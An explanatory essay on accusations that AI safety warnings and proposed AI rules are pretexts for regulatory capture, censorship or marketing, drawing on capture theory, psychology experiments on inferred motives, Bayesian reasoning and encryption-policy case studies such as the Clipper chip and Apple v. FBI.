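# When AI safety arguments are taken for pretexts, and what that costs regulation

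## What it means to call a safety argument a pretext

Governments and companies often defend rules for a new technology by pointing to the harm it could do. Some people suspect another purpose, such as censorship, political control or protection from competitors. Artificial intelligence has produced a large dispute of this kind. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models, and within nine hours the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had backed him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). That night David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop."

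A pretext is a reason that someone gives for an action in place of their real reason. The stated reason may well be true. If a police officer stops a car for a broken tail light because he hopes to search it for drugs, the tail light is a pretext even though it is broken. Calling a safety argument for a rule a pretext means claiming that safety is not the real reason for the rule.

### The versions of the charge

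Sacks was making the capture charge, which is that a safety argument's hidden aim is to protect incumbents (companies already established in a market) from competition. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would displace product liability, the legal duty to pay for the harm a product does. This charge comes most often from opponents of new regulation, investors, and developers of smaller or openly released models. Even Joe Lonsdale, who has money in Anthropic, said that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing risked an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

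The censorship charge is that a safety argument hides an aim to control what people may say, read or build. It is usually made against the state, by civil-liberties groups and by whichever political side is out of power. A wider version concerns political control of the AI companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes supervising AI laboratories somewhat as governments supervise banks, lists this among the risks of its own scheme. An official body with that much power could use safety reporting to watch what the laboratories can do, push them to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish those that fall out of political favour.

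The marketing charge is that companies warn of danger to make their products look powerful. Scholars of media and technology make it, and so do writers on the left. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is that powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. In SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras says that attributing human abilities to the models exaggerates their reach in the eyes of investors and customers. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for this pattern, in which criticism relies on hype and adds to it.

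The same people often add a distraction charge, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a British campaign group, gives copyright theft as one such harm. The marketing and distraction charges both target the warning itself, so people can make them even when no rule has been proposed. The distraction charge is also hard to reconcile with the capture charge, though the same speech by the same executive is used as evidence for both. Sacks fears that alarm will bring in an approval regime, while those who complain of distraction fear that alarm about the future will let companies escape regulation in the present.

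### Three questions that the charge runs together

Whether a danger is real, whether the person warning of it is sincere, and whether the proposed rule is good are separate questions. Suppose the firm that makes most of a country's steam boilers asks the government to require a yearly inspection of every boiler. Boilers do explode, but the firm's owner cares nothing about that and wants to ruin the small workshops that cannot afford an inspector. The rule is still good if the inspectors find cracks before boilers burst.

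Suppose a second owner lost a brother in a boiler explosion and campaigns out of grief, but drafts a law that has inspectors check only the paint. The danger is real and the owner is sincere, but the rule is useless. A third owner sincerely but wrongly believes that boilers give off a poisonous ray, but the inspections this owner wins may still catch cracks.

The critics of September 2026 hold several of these positions. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that the researchers who warn of extinction mean what they say, but he denies the danger. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so anyone who describes a machine as "wanting" to survive mistakes a regularity in its output for a cause. That argument bears more on how to describe the behaviour than on whether it could do harm. Dave Karpf, who writes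 about the manifestos of technology executives, also thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though he does not say the same of Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to the rules, which he says all happen to benefit Anthropic. Lonsdale also calls safety "a real thing" and opposes the rules. Senén Barro, another of the Spanish researchers in the SMC Spain briefing, comes close to the third boiler owner's case. He sees no basis for saying that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, but he still worries about cybersecurity and the lack of a regulatory framework.

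Serazio's position is the hardest to classify. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help sell the product whether or not anyone intends them to. This describes an effect of the warnings and leaves the motive open, so it is not strictly a claim about pretext, and evidence that Amodei is sincere would not refute it.

### What a speaker's interest proves

Many people conclude that a danger isn't real because those warning about it gain from the warning. Logicians call this a circumstantial ad hominem, which means dismissing a claim because of the speaker's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with factory owners who commission studies showing that their pollution is within the law. The owners profit from that result, but the studies may still be sound, because who commissioned them doesn't change how much the factories pollute.

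The owners' interest still matters, however, because a warning is weaker evidence when the speaker stands to gain from it. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* notes that arguments about a speaker's circumstances have legitimate uses as well as fallacious ones. For example, a listener might start by giving some danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A speaker with nothing to gain might warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those rates, which is 8, and gets 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. If the speaker has something to sell, and the rates are 90 and 80 per cent instead, the ratio drops to 1.125 and the listener finishes at about 11 per cent.

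So a speaker's interest can make a warning almost worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. The listener's estimate stays at about the 10 per cent they started with. For it to fall below that, they would have to think the speaker more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, which would be strange to believe even of someone with an interest in raising it.

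The discount also applies only to the part of a warning that rests on the speaker's word. If outsiders can repeat the measurements at the factory, the owner's motive no longer matters. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Nobody can check that estimate by repeating a test, so believing it depends more on trusting him. The speaker's interest also matters more for the third question, because several rules might reduce the same danger, and a company that helps choose among them can be expected to prefer the one that suits it.

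### Regulatory capture

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* gave the suspicion its standard academic form in 1971. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his account, they want control over who may enter the market more than they want a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy. He applied this to the American quotas on imported oil, which their defenders justified as a measure of national defence. He compared the quotas with that stated purpose and argued that a tariff would have served it more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits of shutting out foreign oil. Under the quotas the industry kept those profits, and consumers paid about $5 billion a year in higher prices.

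A poor fit between a rule and its stated reason is better evidence of a pretext than the mere fact that somebody gains. Stigler's study of truck regulation describes a crude case from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads cannot explain the difference, since a heavy truck wears out a road whichever stations it serves. But the same study also has evidence against a purely cynical reading. Across 48 states, weight limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where trucks threatened the railways less, where farmers owned more of them, and where the roads were better. A real concern for the roads would produce that last result, although Stigler allowed that the causation could run the other way. Public and private reasons can shape the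 same rule. The biggest firms did not always benefit most, either. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their review of it. Later writers have defined the phrase both broadly and narrowly. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, so almost every law that attracts lobbying qualifies. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, set out in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is much narrower. It requires that regulation turn "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry's own intent and action cause this.

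The narrow definition is more useful here because it separates capture from rules that favour incumbents only as a side effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large companies can bear the high cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones. Requiring that proof may protect patients on balance and still give incumbents an advantage. To show capture, a critic would have to show that the drug companies shaped the requirement for that purpose.

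Few critics go that far. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compare the usual evidence of regulatory capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the son quarrelling with his father days before the father's death. The quarrel makes the son a suspect but would not convict him. They think capture is real and dangerous, but in their closing chapter they treat it as something that varies in degree and kind. Carpenter has conceded in ProMarket that scholars have no agreed warning signs for capture and that "the public interest" is hard to pin down. He suggests looking for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed.

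Companies can capture policy by preventing rules as well as by asking for them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts' main worry, which differs from what Sacks described, was that industry influence would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up at all, as a channel for that influence.

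### The AI rules in dispute

Most of the argument concerns four kinds of measure. Disclosure rules require developers to publish how they check their models for danger and to report serious incidents. Independent testing requires outsiders to examine the models. Amodei's version would give evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the company, and OpenAI has called for common testing requirements and clear incident-reporting rules, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Size thresholds limit the other rules to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), typically based on the computation used to train a model or the company's revenue. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes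 that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Some of these measures are more open to the charge of capture than others. A licence comes closest to the control of entry that Stigler described. His examples included an American aviation board that, when he wrote, had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938. Disclosure doesn't directly keep anyone out, but any duty can do so in practice if it is expensive enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* points out that heavy compliance costs entrench incumbents when only large laboratories can pay them. A threshold that exempts small companies is meant to prevent this.

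### Legitimacy, and what a rule loses without it

Legitimacy is the belief that a rule or rule-maker has the right to be obeyed, even among people who dislike the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler made it central to the study of compliance with *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about everyday laws such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the authorities were legitimate reported breaking these laws less often, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than their estimate of the risk of punishment did. It depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities were fair, which they judged partly by whether officials were honest and trying to do right. Anyone who calls a safety argument a pretext is questioning those motives. Tyler studied private citizens' accounts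 of their own conduct, though, and a company with lawyers may respond more to the size of the fine.

A legitimacy cost is the support, trust or willingness to comply that a rule loses because people disbelieve its stated reason. Theplainest form is lower support among voters and legislators. People who still want something done can also turn to a different rule or regulator. Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline companies. Karpf wants the government to impose oversight, and doubts that evaluators a company invites in will stay independent of it. After a law takes effect, firms that see it as a favour to their rivals may do the least its wording allows. A legislature that stops to ask who really wanted a bill may pass it a year late or not at all.

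In the extreme case, Carpenter and Moss write, people believe that special interests always win, and this weakens their trust in government. They add that casual claims of capture tend to come with demands to abandon regulations that reform might have repaired, though they mostly assert this link rather than measure it. A loss of legitimacy doesn't always harm the public, because when the charge is correct and the rule is bad, disbelief may stop the rule.

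## How people infer a hidden motive

The psychologists Gilbert and Malone, writing about how people explain one another's behaviour, start from the problem that "a person's inner self is hidden from view". A listener who wonders why a company wants a rule therefore has to infer the motive from what is visible. When Amodei called for slower AI development, he gave danger as his reason. Sacks's talk of a cartel offered a second explanation for the same speech, and anyone who found it plausible had reason to find the first less convincing. Such a listener may think less of Amodei and may also come to doubt the danger.

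### Discounting

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley named the central step in this reasoning "discounting". People give less weight to one possible cause of an event when they can see another. If a boiler maker with no competitors asks for yearly inspections, the danger of explosions is the obvious explanation. If small workshops are taking his customers, he has two possible reasons, and his request is weaker evidence of either. Kelley's augmentation principle covers the opposite case, in which a person has a reason not to act. If the boiler maker asks for inspections that would cost him more than anybody else, people conclude that the danger must be serious.

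Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken applied these ideas to persuasion in an experiment published in 1978, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a pro-environment speech. Some participants learned of his past ties, either to industry or to environmental groups. Others learned about his audience, which consisted either of company workers or of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

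The speech was more persuasive when it went against what people expected of the speaker. A former ally of industry who argued for protecting the river convinced more people than a former ally of the environmentalists, and a candidate who made the same argument to the company's own workers convinced more people than one who made it to the company's critics. Participants considered the man with environmental ties sincere but supposed that his past had given him a one-sided view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. They were harsher on the man who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, considering him insincere (a reporting bias).

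Critics in the AI dispute allege both biases. Seymour attributes something like a knowledge bias to the researchers who warn of extinction, since he grants that they are sincere but thinks they misdescribe their own machines. Critics who call the warnings marketing more often allege a reporting bias, with investors as the audience.

The 1978 experiment compared speakers who met expectations with speakers who defied them, so some of the gap may be a bonus for speaking against self-interest rather than a penalty for speaking in line with it. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano that included a speaker about whom listeners had formed no expectations. A speaker who said what people expected was slightly less credible than this speaker but just as persuasive. Wood adds that the predicted effects did not appear in every study, perhaps because few researchers had checked what their listeners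 expected beforehand.

People tend to take behaviour at face value even when they know about the pressures behind it, a habit psychologists call the correspondence bias. Readers who know that a teacher told a student which side of an argument to defend in an essay still tend to think the student agrees with it. In a 1990 study by Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller, readers learned instead that the student had chosen his own side, but also that his professor held strong views on the subject and that the essay matched them. These readers no longer assumed that he meant what he wrote.

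In Fein's 1996 experiments, readers who suspected an ulterior motive weighed the possible causes of someone's behaviour more actively than trusting readers did. Their suspicion was closer to uncertainty than to a firm conclusion, since they were quite willing to take the behaviour at face value if they then learned something that made the ulterior motive unlikely.

In 1994, the advertising researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a theory of how such suspicion arises, called the persuasion knowledge model. In this model, people learn the tactics others use to persuade them, and they combine this knowledge with what they know about the speaker and the topic. Once they recognise a tactic, they interpret the same words differently, so a shop assistant's compliment becomes a sales technique. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested part of this theory in 2000, using a shop assistant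 who flattered a customer. Distracted people were slower to suspect the flattery, unless the motive was obvious. The term "criti-hype" may also work as persuasion knowledge, because readers who have learned it have a ready-made explanation for the next warning from an AI company, whatever that warning contains.

### Public-spirited reasons and business reasons

People seem inclined to discount the public-spirited reasons a company gives for doing something profitable. *Different shades of greenwashing*, a study of misleading environmental claims, uses the term "motive greenwashing" for a gap between a company's stated and real motives for environmentally friendly behaviour. Accusing a company of motive greenwashing therefore amounts to accusing it of using a pretext. If people discount such reasons heavily enough, a company might be better off admitting that it expects to make money.

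Researchers at Leiden University tested this on carbon capture and storage, in which power plants catch their carbon dioxide and pipe it underground. *Organizational motives and communications* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009) begins with an online survey of 264 Dutch adults, of whom 143 rated one of three real environmental groups and 121 rated one of three real industrial companies. Trust averaged 5.02 for the environmental groups and 4.27 for the companies on a scale from 1 to 7, though respondents thought both equally competent. They believed that the groups acted mainly for the public and the companies mainly for themselves. The difference in trust disappeared once the researchers took those beliefs into account. Because the survey measured existing opinions, it can't prove that beliefs about motive caused the difference in trust.

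In a second study, 78 students read part of a report in favour of carbon storage, written either by environmental groups or by industry. The report argued either that the technology would reduce acid pollution or that it would help Dutch exports. Thirty other students had already rated the two arguments as about equally credible. Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched what people expected of its source and 3.55 when it did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Perceived honesty averaged 4.13 and 3.45, a statistically significant difference. The lower averages combine companies that talked about the environment with environmental groups that talked about exports, so the result is not only about companies.

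In the third study, fifty-one students read a report from industry that contained two environmental arguments, two economic ones, or one of each. Trust averaged 2.84 with the environmental arguments, 3.84 with the economic ones and 4.10 with the mixture. So an environmental argument did not reduce trust when the companies also named their own interest. Terwel and colleagues applied this to the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell wanted to sink in deep water in 1995. Shell told the public that the environmental risk was negligible, and Greenpeace replied that sinking the platform was simply cheap. The researchers think sinking it was probably the better option, and they argue that the public would have been more willing to accept it if Shell had admitted that it would save money. That is a guess about one case, but it shows how a correct claim can fail to persuade people because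 the speaker left out a motive.

In a study by De Vries, Terwel and colleagues (2015), *Sustainability or Profitability?*, students read the website of a fictitious company, Baptiste Oil and Gas, that was investing in carbon storage. *Pitfalls in the Communication about CO2 Capture and Storage* (De Vries, 2014) gives the wording of the two versions. One explained the investment by extinctions and rising temperatures and sea levels, and ended by saying that the company invested "because of the natural environment". The other described the sale of expertise and emission rights and ended "because of the profit". The students then rated how much they thought the company was greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it was.

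In all three experiments the environmental reason drew much more suspicion than the profit reason. In the first, a group given no reason averaged 5.79 for suspicion, about as high as the 5.50 of the group given the environmental reason. Students therefore suspected an oil company that invested in green technology even when it gave no reason, and admitting a profit motive reduced that suspicion. Participants in the second experiment also said whether they thought the company was after publicity, a good image or new customers, and their answers statistically accounted for the effect. In the third, the company explicitly denied the other motive, and the effect held for people with low or moderate general scepticism but not for the most sceptical.

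A larger test did not reproduce these results. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway after preregistering their plan. They recruited 516 people, 176 of them in the two groups that copied the original. The table covers the experiments that directly compared the two reasons. The effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, and by convention 0.8 is large. A positive figure means the environmental reason did worse.

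| Experiment | People | What they rated (1 to 7) | Environmental reason | Profit reason | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terwel and colleagues, third study | 51, in three groups | Trust | 2.84 | 3.84 | about 1.0 |
| de Vries and colleagues, first | 57, in three groups | Suspected greenwashing | 5.50 | 3.56 | 1.26 |
| de Vries and colleagues, second | 46 | Suspected greenwashing | 4.96 | 3.65 | 0.98 |
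| de Vries and colleagues, third | 54 | Suspected greenwashing | 5.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 |
| Løhre and colleagues | 176 | Suspected greenwashing | 4.30 | 4.41 | −0.09 |

The Norwegian estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.21, which rules out an effect close to the original size but not a small one. A weakness of the replication is that 47 per cent of participants failed to identify the motive they had just read about, though the results were similar without them. The original experiments had only 157 participants in total after exclusions, and statistically significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the effect.

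The wording of the questions may also have mattered. The first Dutch experiment measured greenwashing by asking whether the company wanted to improve its reputation "by presenting itself as an environmentally friendly organization". A company that has just said its motive is money is hardly presenting itself that way, so it gets a low greenwashing score almost automatically. Løhre and colleagues asked instead about the company's reason for investing.

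They also asked how much people liked the company. The profit reason scored lowest, about half a point below the environmental reason and 0.4 below a mixture of the two. They discuss related American research by Makov and Newman, in which people rated green projects more harshly when the company also profited. The firms in that research had greener reputations than an oil company, which may explain part of the difference.

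Suspicion of corporate motives is therefore well established. Even in the Norwegian study, people agreed, at around 5 out of 7, that the company was acting for strategic reasons, whatever reason it had given. There is less evidence that people trust a public-spirited reason less than an admitted business reason. That claim rests on a few small experiments with Dutch students, and the best test of it did not support it. Companies that gave both reasons were trusted about as much in the Netherlands, and liked about as much in Norway, as companies that gave only the more effective reason. None of these companies was asking the government for a rule that would also bind its competitors, and that request might raise more suspicion than an investment does.

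### What a suspicious listener should believe

The earlier example of Bayes' rule gave a speaker fixed rates of warning. Real listeners are usually unsure whether a speaker is sincere or strategic, so the calculation has to combine both possibilities. For example, a listener might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger is real. A sincere speaker warns of it 90 per cent of the time if it is real and 10 per cent if it isn't. A strategic speaker, who gains from alarm, warns 90 per cent of the time either way.

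Suppose the listener sees a 20 per cent chance that the speaker is strategic. If the danger is real, both kinds of speaker warn 90 per cent of the time. If it is not, a strategic speaker still warns 90 per cent of the time and the other kind 10 per cent, so the chance of a warning is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9), or 26 per cent. Since the listener began at even odds, their belief that the danger is real after hearing a warning is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.26), or about 78 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance that the speaker is strategic, the chance of a false alarm rises to 74 per cent and belief reaches only about 55 per cent. If the listener is certain that the speaker is strategic, a warning is equally likely in both cases, so belief stays at 50 per cent and, as in the earlier example, does not fall below its starting level.

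A warning should also make the listener more suspicious of the speaker, because strategic speakers warn more often than sincere ones. A listener who was 80 per cent sure the speaker was strategic should be 88 per cent sure after hearing the warning, even as their belief in the danger rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

Now suppose that the warning is expensive to give, perhaps because the speaker has to stop selling something. Economists call this a costly signal, which people believe because an insincere speaker would find it too expensive. Suppose the strategic speaker gives this warning only 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the danger is real, while the sincere speaker behaves as before. At 80 per cent suspicion, the chance of a warning is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2), or 34 per cent, if the danger is real, and (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.2), or 18 per cent, if it isn't. Belief in the danger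 rises to 0.34 / 0.52, or about 65 per cent, and suspicion of the speaker falls from 80 to about 62 per cent.

The cost helps because it deters the pretender more than the sincere speaker. If it also halved the sincere speaker's rates, to 45 and 5 per cent, belief would reach only about 60 per cent. A listener who is already certain that the speaker is strategic would learn nothing from the warning, however high the cost, because such a speaker still gives it equally often whether or not the danger is real. The candidate who defended the river in front of the company's workers sent a costly signal, since he risked losing their votes. Sacks was demanding such a signal when he issued his dare to Anthropic and OpenAI.

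### Speaker and claim

People keep their opinion of a speaker partly separate from their opinion of the claim. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) invented a news outlet and told some of 2,497 Americans that it had won a prize for independent journalism, and others that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism. Compared with no information, the mock prize lowered trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Participants later read opinion pieces under the outlet's name. On subsidies for shorter working hours, a less partisan issue, the outlet's reputation had no detectable effect on how much the article changed people's minds. On gun control and trade it had some effect, mostly when an outlet with a good reputation argued the conservative side.

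An experiment on corporate greenwashing supports the same conclusion. *Making Green Stuff?* (2018) found that greenwashing badly damages people's view of a company's integrity, though it slightly improves their view of its environmental performance.

The discount people apply to a suspect speaker can also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the idea that listeners who suspect a speaker's motives resist the message at first and later remember it without remembering who delivered it. In their experiment, expert authors changed more minds than untrustworthy ones. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect* reports that the credibility of the source no longer mattered four weeks later. By the standard of the calculation above, this is an error in the suspect speaker's favour, because someone who forgets that a warning came from a salesman will believe it more than they should.

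### Cynicism, partisanship and backlash

Some people distrust companies before hearing what they have to say. In *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, Barcellos and Emett (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,225 American adults, who estimated on average that about half of all public companies commit financial misreporting or other misconduct each year. That is far above the documented rate, although the documented rate excludes undetected misconduct. Barcellos and Emett distinguish cynics, who rely on a negative belief formed in advance, from sceptics, who suspend judgment and look for evidence, much as Fein's suspicious readers did.

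In the Bayesian example, a cynic is someone who starts at 80 or 95 per cent suspicion. That starting point may be inaccurate, but it is a fault in reasoning only if no evidence can change it. There is fairly encouraging evidence that it can change. In six further experiments with 1,197 people, Barcellos and Emett found that people were more cynical about large companies than small ones because they judged them to be more driven by profit. Cynicism fell when a company described commitments beyond profit, even among political conservatives. So most people are not at 100 per cent suspicion, and a public-spirited statement can improve a company's image, which fits the Norwegian results better than the Dutch ones. Part of the distrust towards a frontier developer may also come from its size, before anyone has examined what it proposes.

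Partisan reading of motives departs more seriously from the calculation, which assumes that listeners decide how far to trust a speaker before they hear the conclusion. Many people seem to judge the conclusion first. Psychologists attribute this to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. People with that conviction have to explain why others disagree, and bias is a convenient answer. Wood similarly predicted that when a speaker's position is far from the listener's own, the listener will not believe that the facts led the speaker to it, and will see bias even if the speaker has argued against self-interest. If that is right, costly signals will work least well on listeners who strongly disagree with the speaker.

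Psychologists have good evidence that people tend to see bias in their opponents, but the effect of this tendency on persuasion is less clear. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or equally persuasive, depending partly on the listener's initial opinion. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess found only suggestive differences between supporters of the two American parties.

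Backlash goes further than either, because a distrusted speaker pushes people away from the position the speaker supports. The main experimental evidence comes from the same Leiden group's *Competence-Based and Integrity-Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance of Carbon Dioxide Capture* (2009). In one experiment, 73 students read about an organisation that was either knowledgeable or ill-informed about carbon dioxide and either supported or opposed carbon storage. They followed the knowledgeable organisation, with acceptance averaging 4.71 when it was in favour and 3.28 when it was against. The ill-informed organisation's stance had no reliable effect, as the Bayesian account would predict.

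The second experiment varied the organisation's honesty instead of its competence, and the result was different. Seventy-five students read that the organisation was either honest or had often misled people when its interests were at stake. When the organisation was dishonest, acceptance of carbon storage averaged 3.59 if it was in favour and 4.72 if it was against. Terwel and colleagues concluded that people had moved in the opposite direction to its advice. When the organisation was honest, acceptance was higher if it was in favour (4.78) than if it was against (4.11), but that difference was not statistically reliable.

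This is weaker evidence that belief fell below its starting point than it first appears. The experiment had no group that read about carbon storage without any organisation's opinion, so it did not measure the starting point. The dishonest supporter may have lowered acceptance, or the dishonest opponent may have raised it. The students' acceptance also shifted more clearly than their beliefs. Their ratings of the technology's benefits changed only slightly, and their ratings of its risks did not depend on the organisation's honesty. Terwel and colleagues suggest that people rejected the position first, then lowered their ratings of the benefits to justify rejecting it.

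It can also be rational to believe a claim less because a dishonest speaker made it. Suppose that a company hides real dangers and exaggerates imaginary ones, warning 50 per cent of the time when a danger is real and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. A listener who thought a danger was 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate to about 36 per cent after hearing the company's warning. Few speakers fit that description. More often, a listener can reasonably count a misleading company's support against the rule it recommends, without changing their estimate of the danger.

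## Encryption: child protection and terrorism as reasons for access

Governments have asked for ways to read encrypted communications since the early 1990s, usually to catch terrorists or people who sexually abuse children. Many critics suspect governments of wanting to watch everybody. This suspicion is closely related to the censorship charge, because people who think officials may be reading their messages can become careful about what they write.

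Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys. The company that carries the messages cannot read them or give the police a readable copy.

### Why a means of access can serve other purposes

One way around encryption is key escrow, in which someone other than the users keeps a copy of each key and hands it over when officials produce a warrant. Another is client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption alone and checks the content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. To find known abuse images, the software calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from each picture and compares it with those of known illegal pictures. To find new images, or adults grooming children, the software has to estimate whether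 a picture or conversation looks suspicious.

Key escrow and scanning software work the same way whatever crime was used to justify them. An escrowed key opens a journalist's messages as easily as a terrorist's, and scanning software flags any content whose fingerprint is on its list. Someone inspecting the fingerprints can't tell whether one represents a photograph of abuse or a cartoon of a president.

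The limits therefore have to come from the law and from the people who run the system, and both can change. In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced a system called Cleanfeed to block child abuse images. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT already had the system, which kept the cost of the order low and helped the studios' case. Legal powers can also be turned to new purposes. In 2008 the council in Poole, in southern England, used a surveillance law associated mainly with terrorism and serious crime to follow a family it suspected of lying about their address to get a school place. A tribunal later ruled that the surveillance was unlawful.

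Outsiders can also take over access built for the authorities. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies, in some cases reaching the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging apps.

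The people who ask for access in these cases may be telling the truth. But an official who only wants to catch child abusers could ask for the same software as one who wants to watch dissidents, so a suspicious listener needs evidence of the motive beyond the request itself.

### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two halves and deposited with two federal agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The administration said that the system would give businesses strong encryption without also protecting drug dealers and terrorists.

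Critics were suspicious because use of the chip was voluntary. They reasoned that criminals would buy something else, so the plan made sense only as a step towards banning the alternatives. The administration said it had no such intention. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to obtain government documents from early 1993. The FBI had advised in them that the technical solution would work only if every encryption product contained it, and that this would require legislation. So some officials wanted more than the announced policy, although the documents don't show that the White House had agreed to such a requirement.

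The government had also classified the chip's encryption method, so most outside experts could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part meant for the police. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to find the key. The receiving chip checked this block against a code with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, and the police could not use that block to find the key.

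In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it. Hardly anyone outside the government bought it, and by 1996 it had failed, though officials kept promoting other forms of key escrow. A National Research Council committee concluded the same year that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without access to classified information.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

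In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but the phone might erase its data if agents kept guessing the passcode. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that removed this protection. Apple refused. James Comey, the FBI's director, said the case was about justice for the victims and not about setting a precedent, but Apple's supporters thought the government wanted a precedent.

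They had some evidence. The government was already seeking Apple's help with about a dozen other phones. The Washington Post had also published an email from August 2015 in which Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the American intelligence agencies, wrote that Congress lacked support for a law on encryption but that the mood could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police. The day before the court hearing in March 2016, the government announced that an outside party had found a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case.

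The Justice Department's inspector general investigated whether FBI officials had misled Congress by saying they could not open the phone. His March 2018 report found that they had not, because they knew of no method when they testified. But he also found that the unit in charge of the phone had failed to ask everyone in the FBI who might have helped. The head of another unit knew an outside firm that had nearly finished a method, but he only started asking for help shortly before the government went to court. A senior official told the inspector general she was worried that the chief of the unit in charge had preferred to win a ruling against Apple. The chief admitted being frustrated that the case could not continue.

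The charge of pretext was therefore wrong about the testimony but probably right about at least one of the people involved. The danger was also real, since 14 people had died. The FBI had no single motive for a listener to discover, and the same is likely true of any large agency or company.

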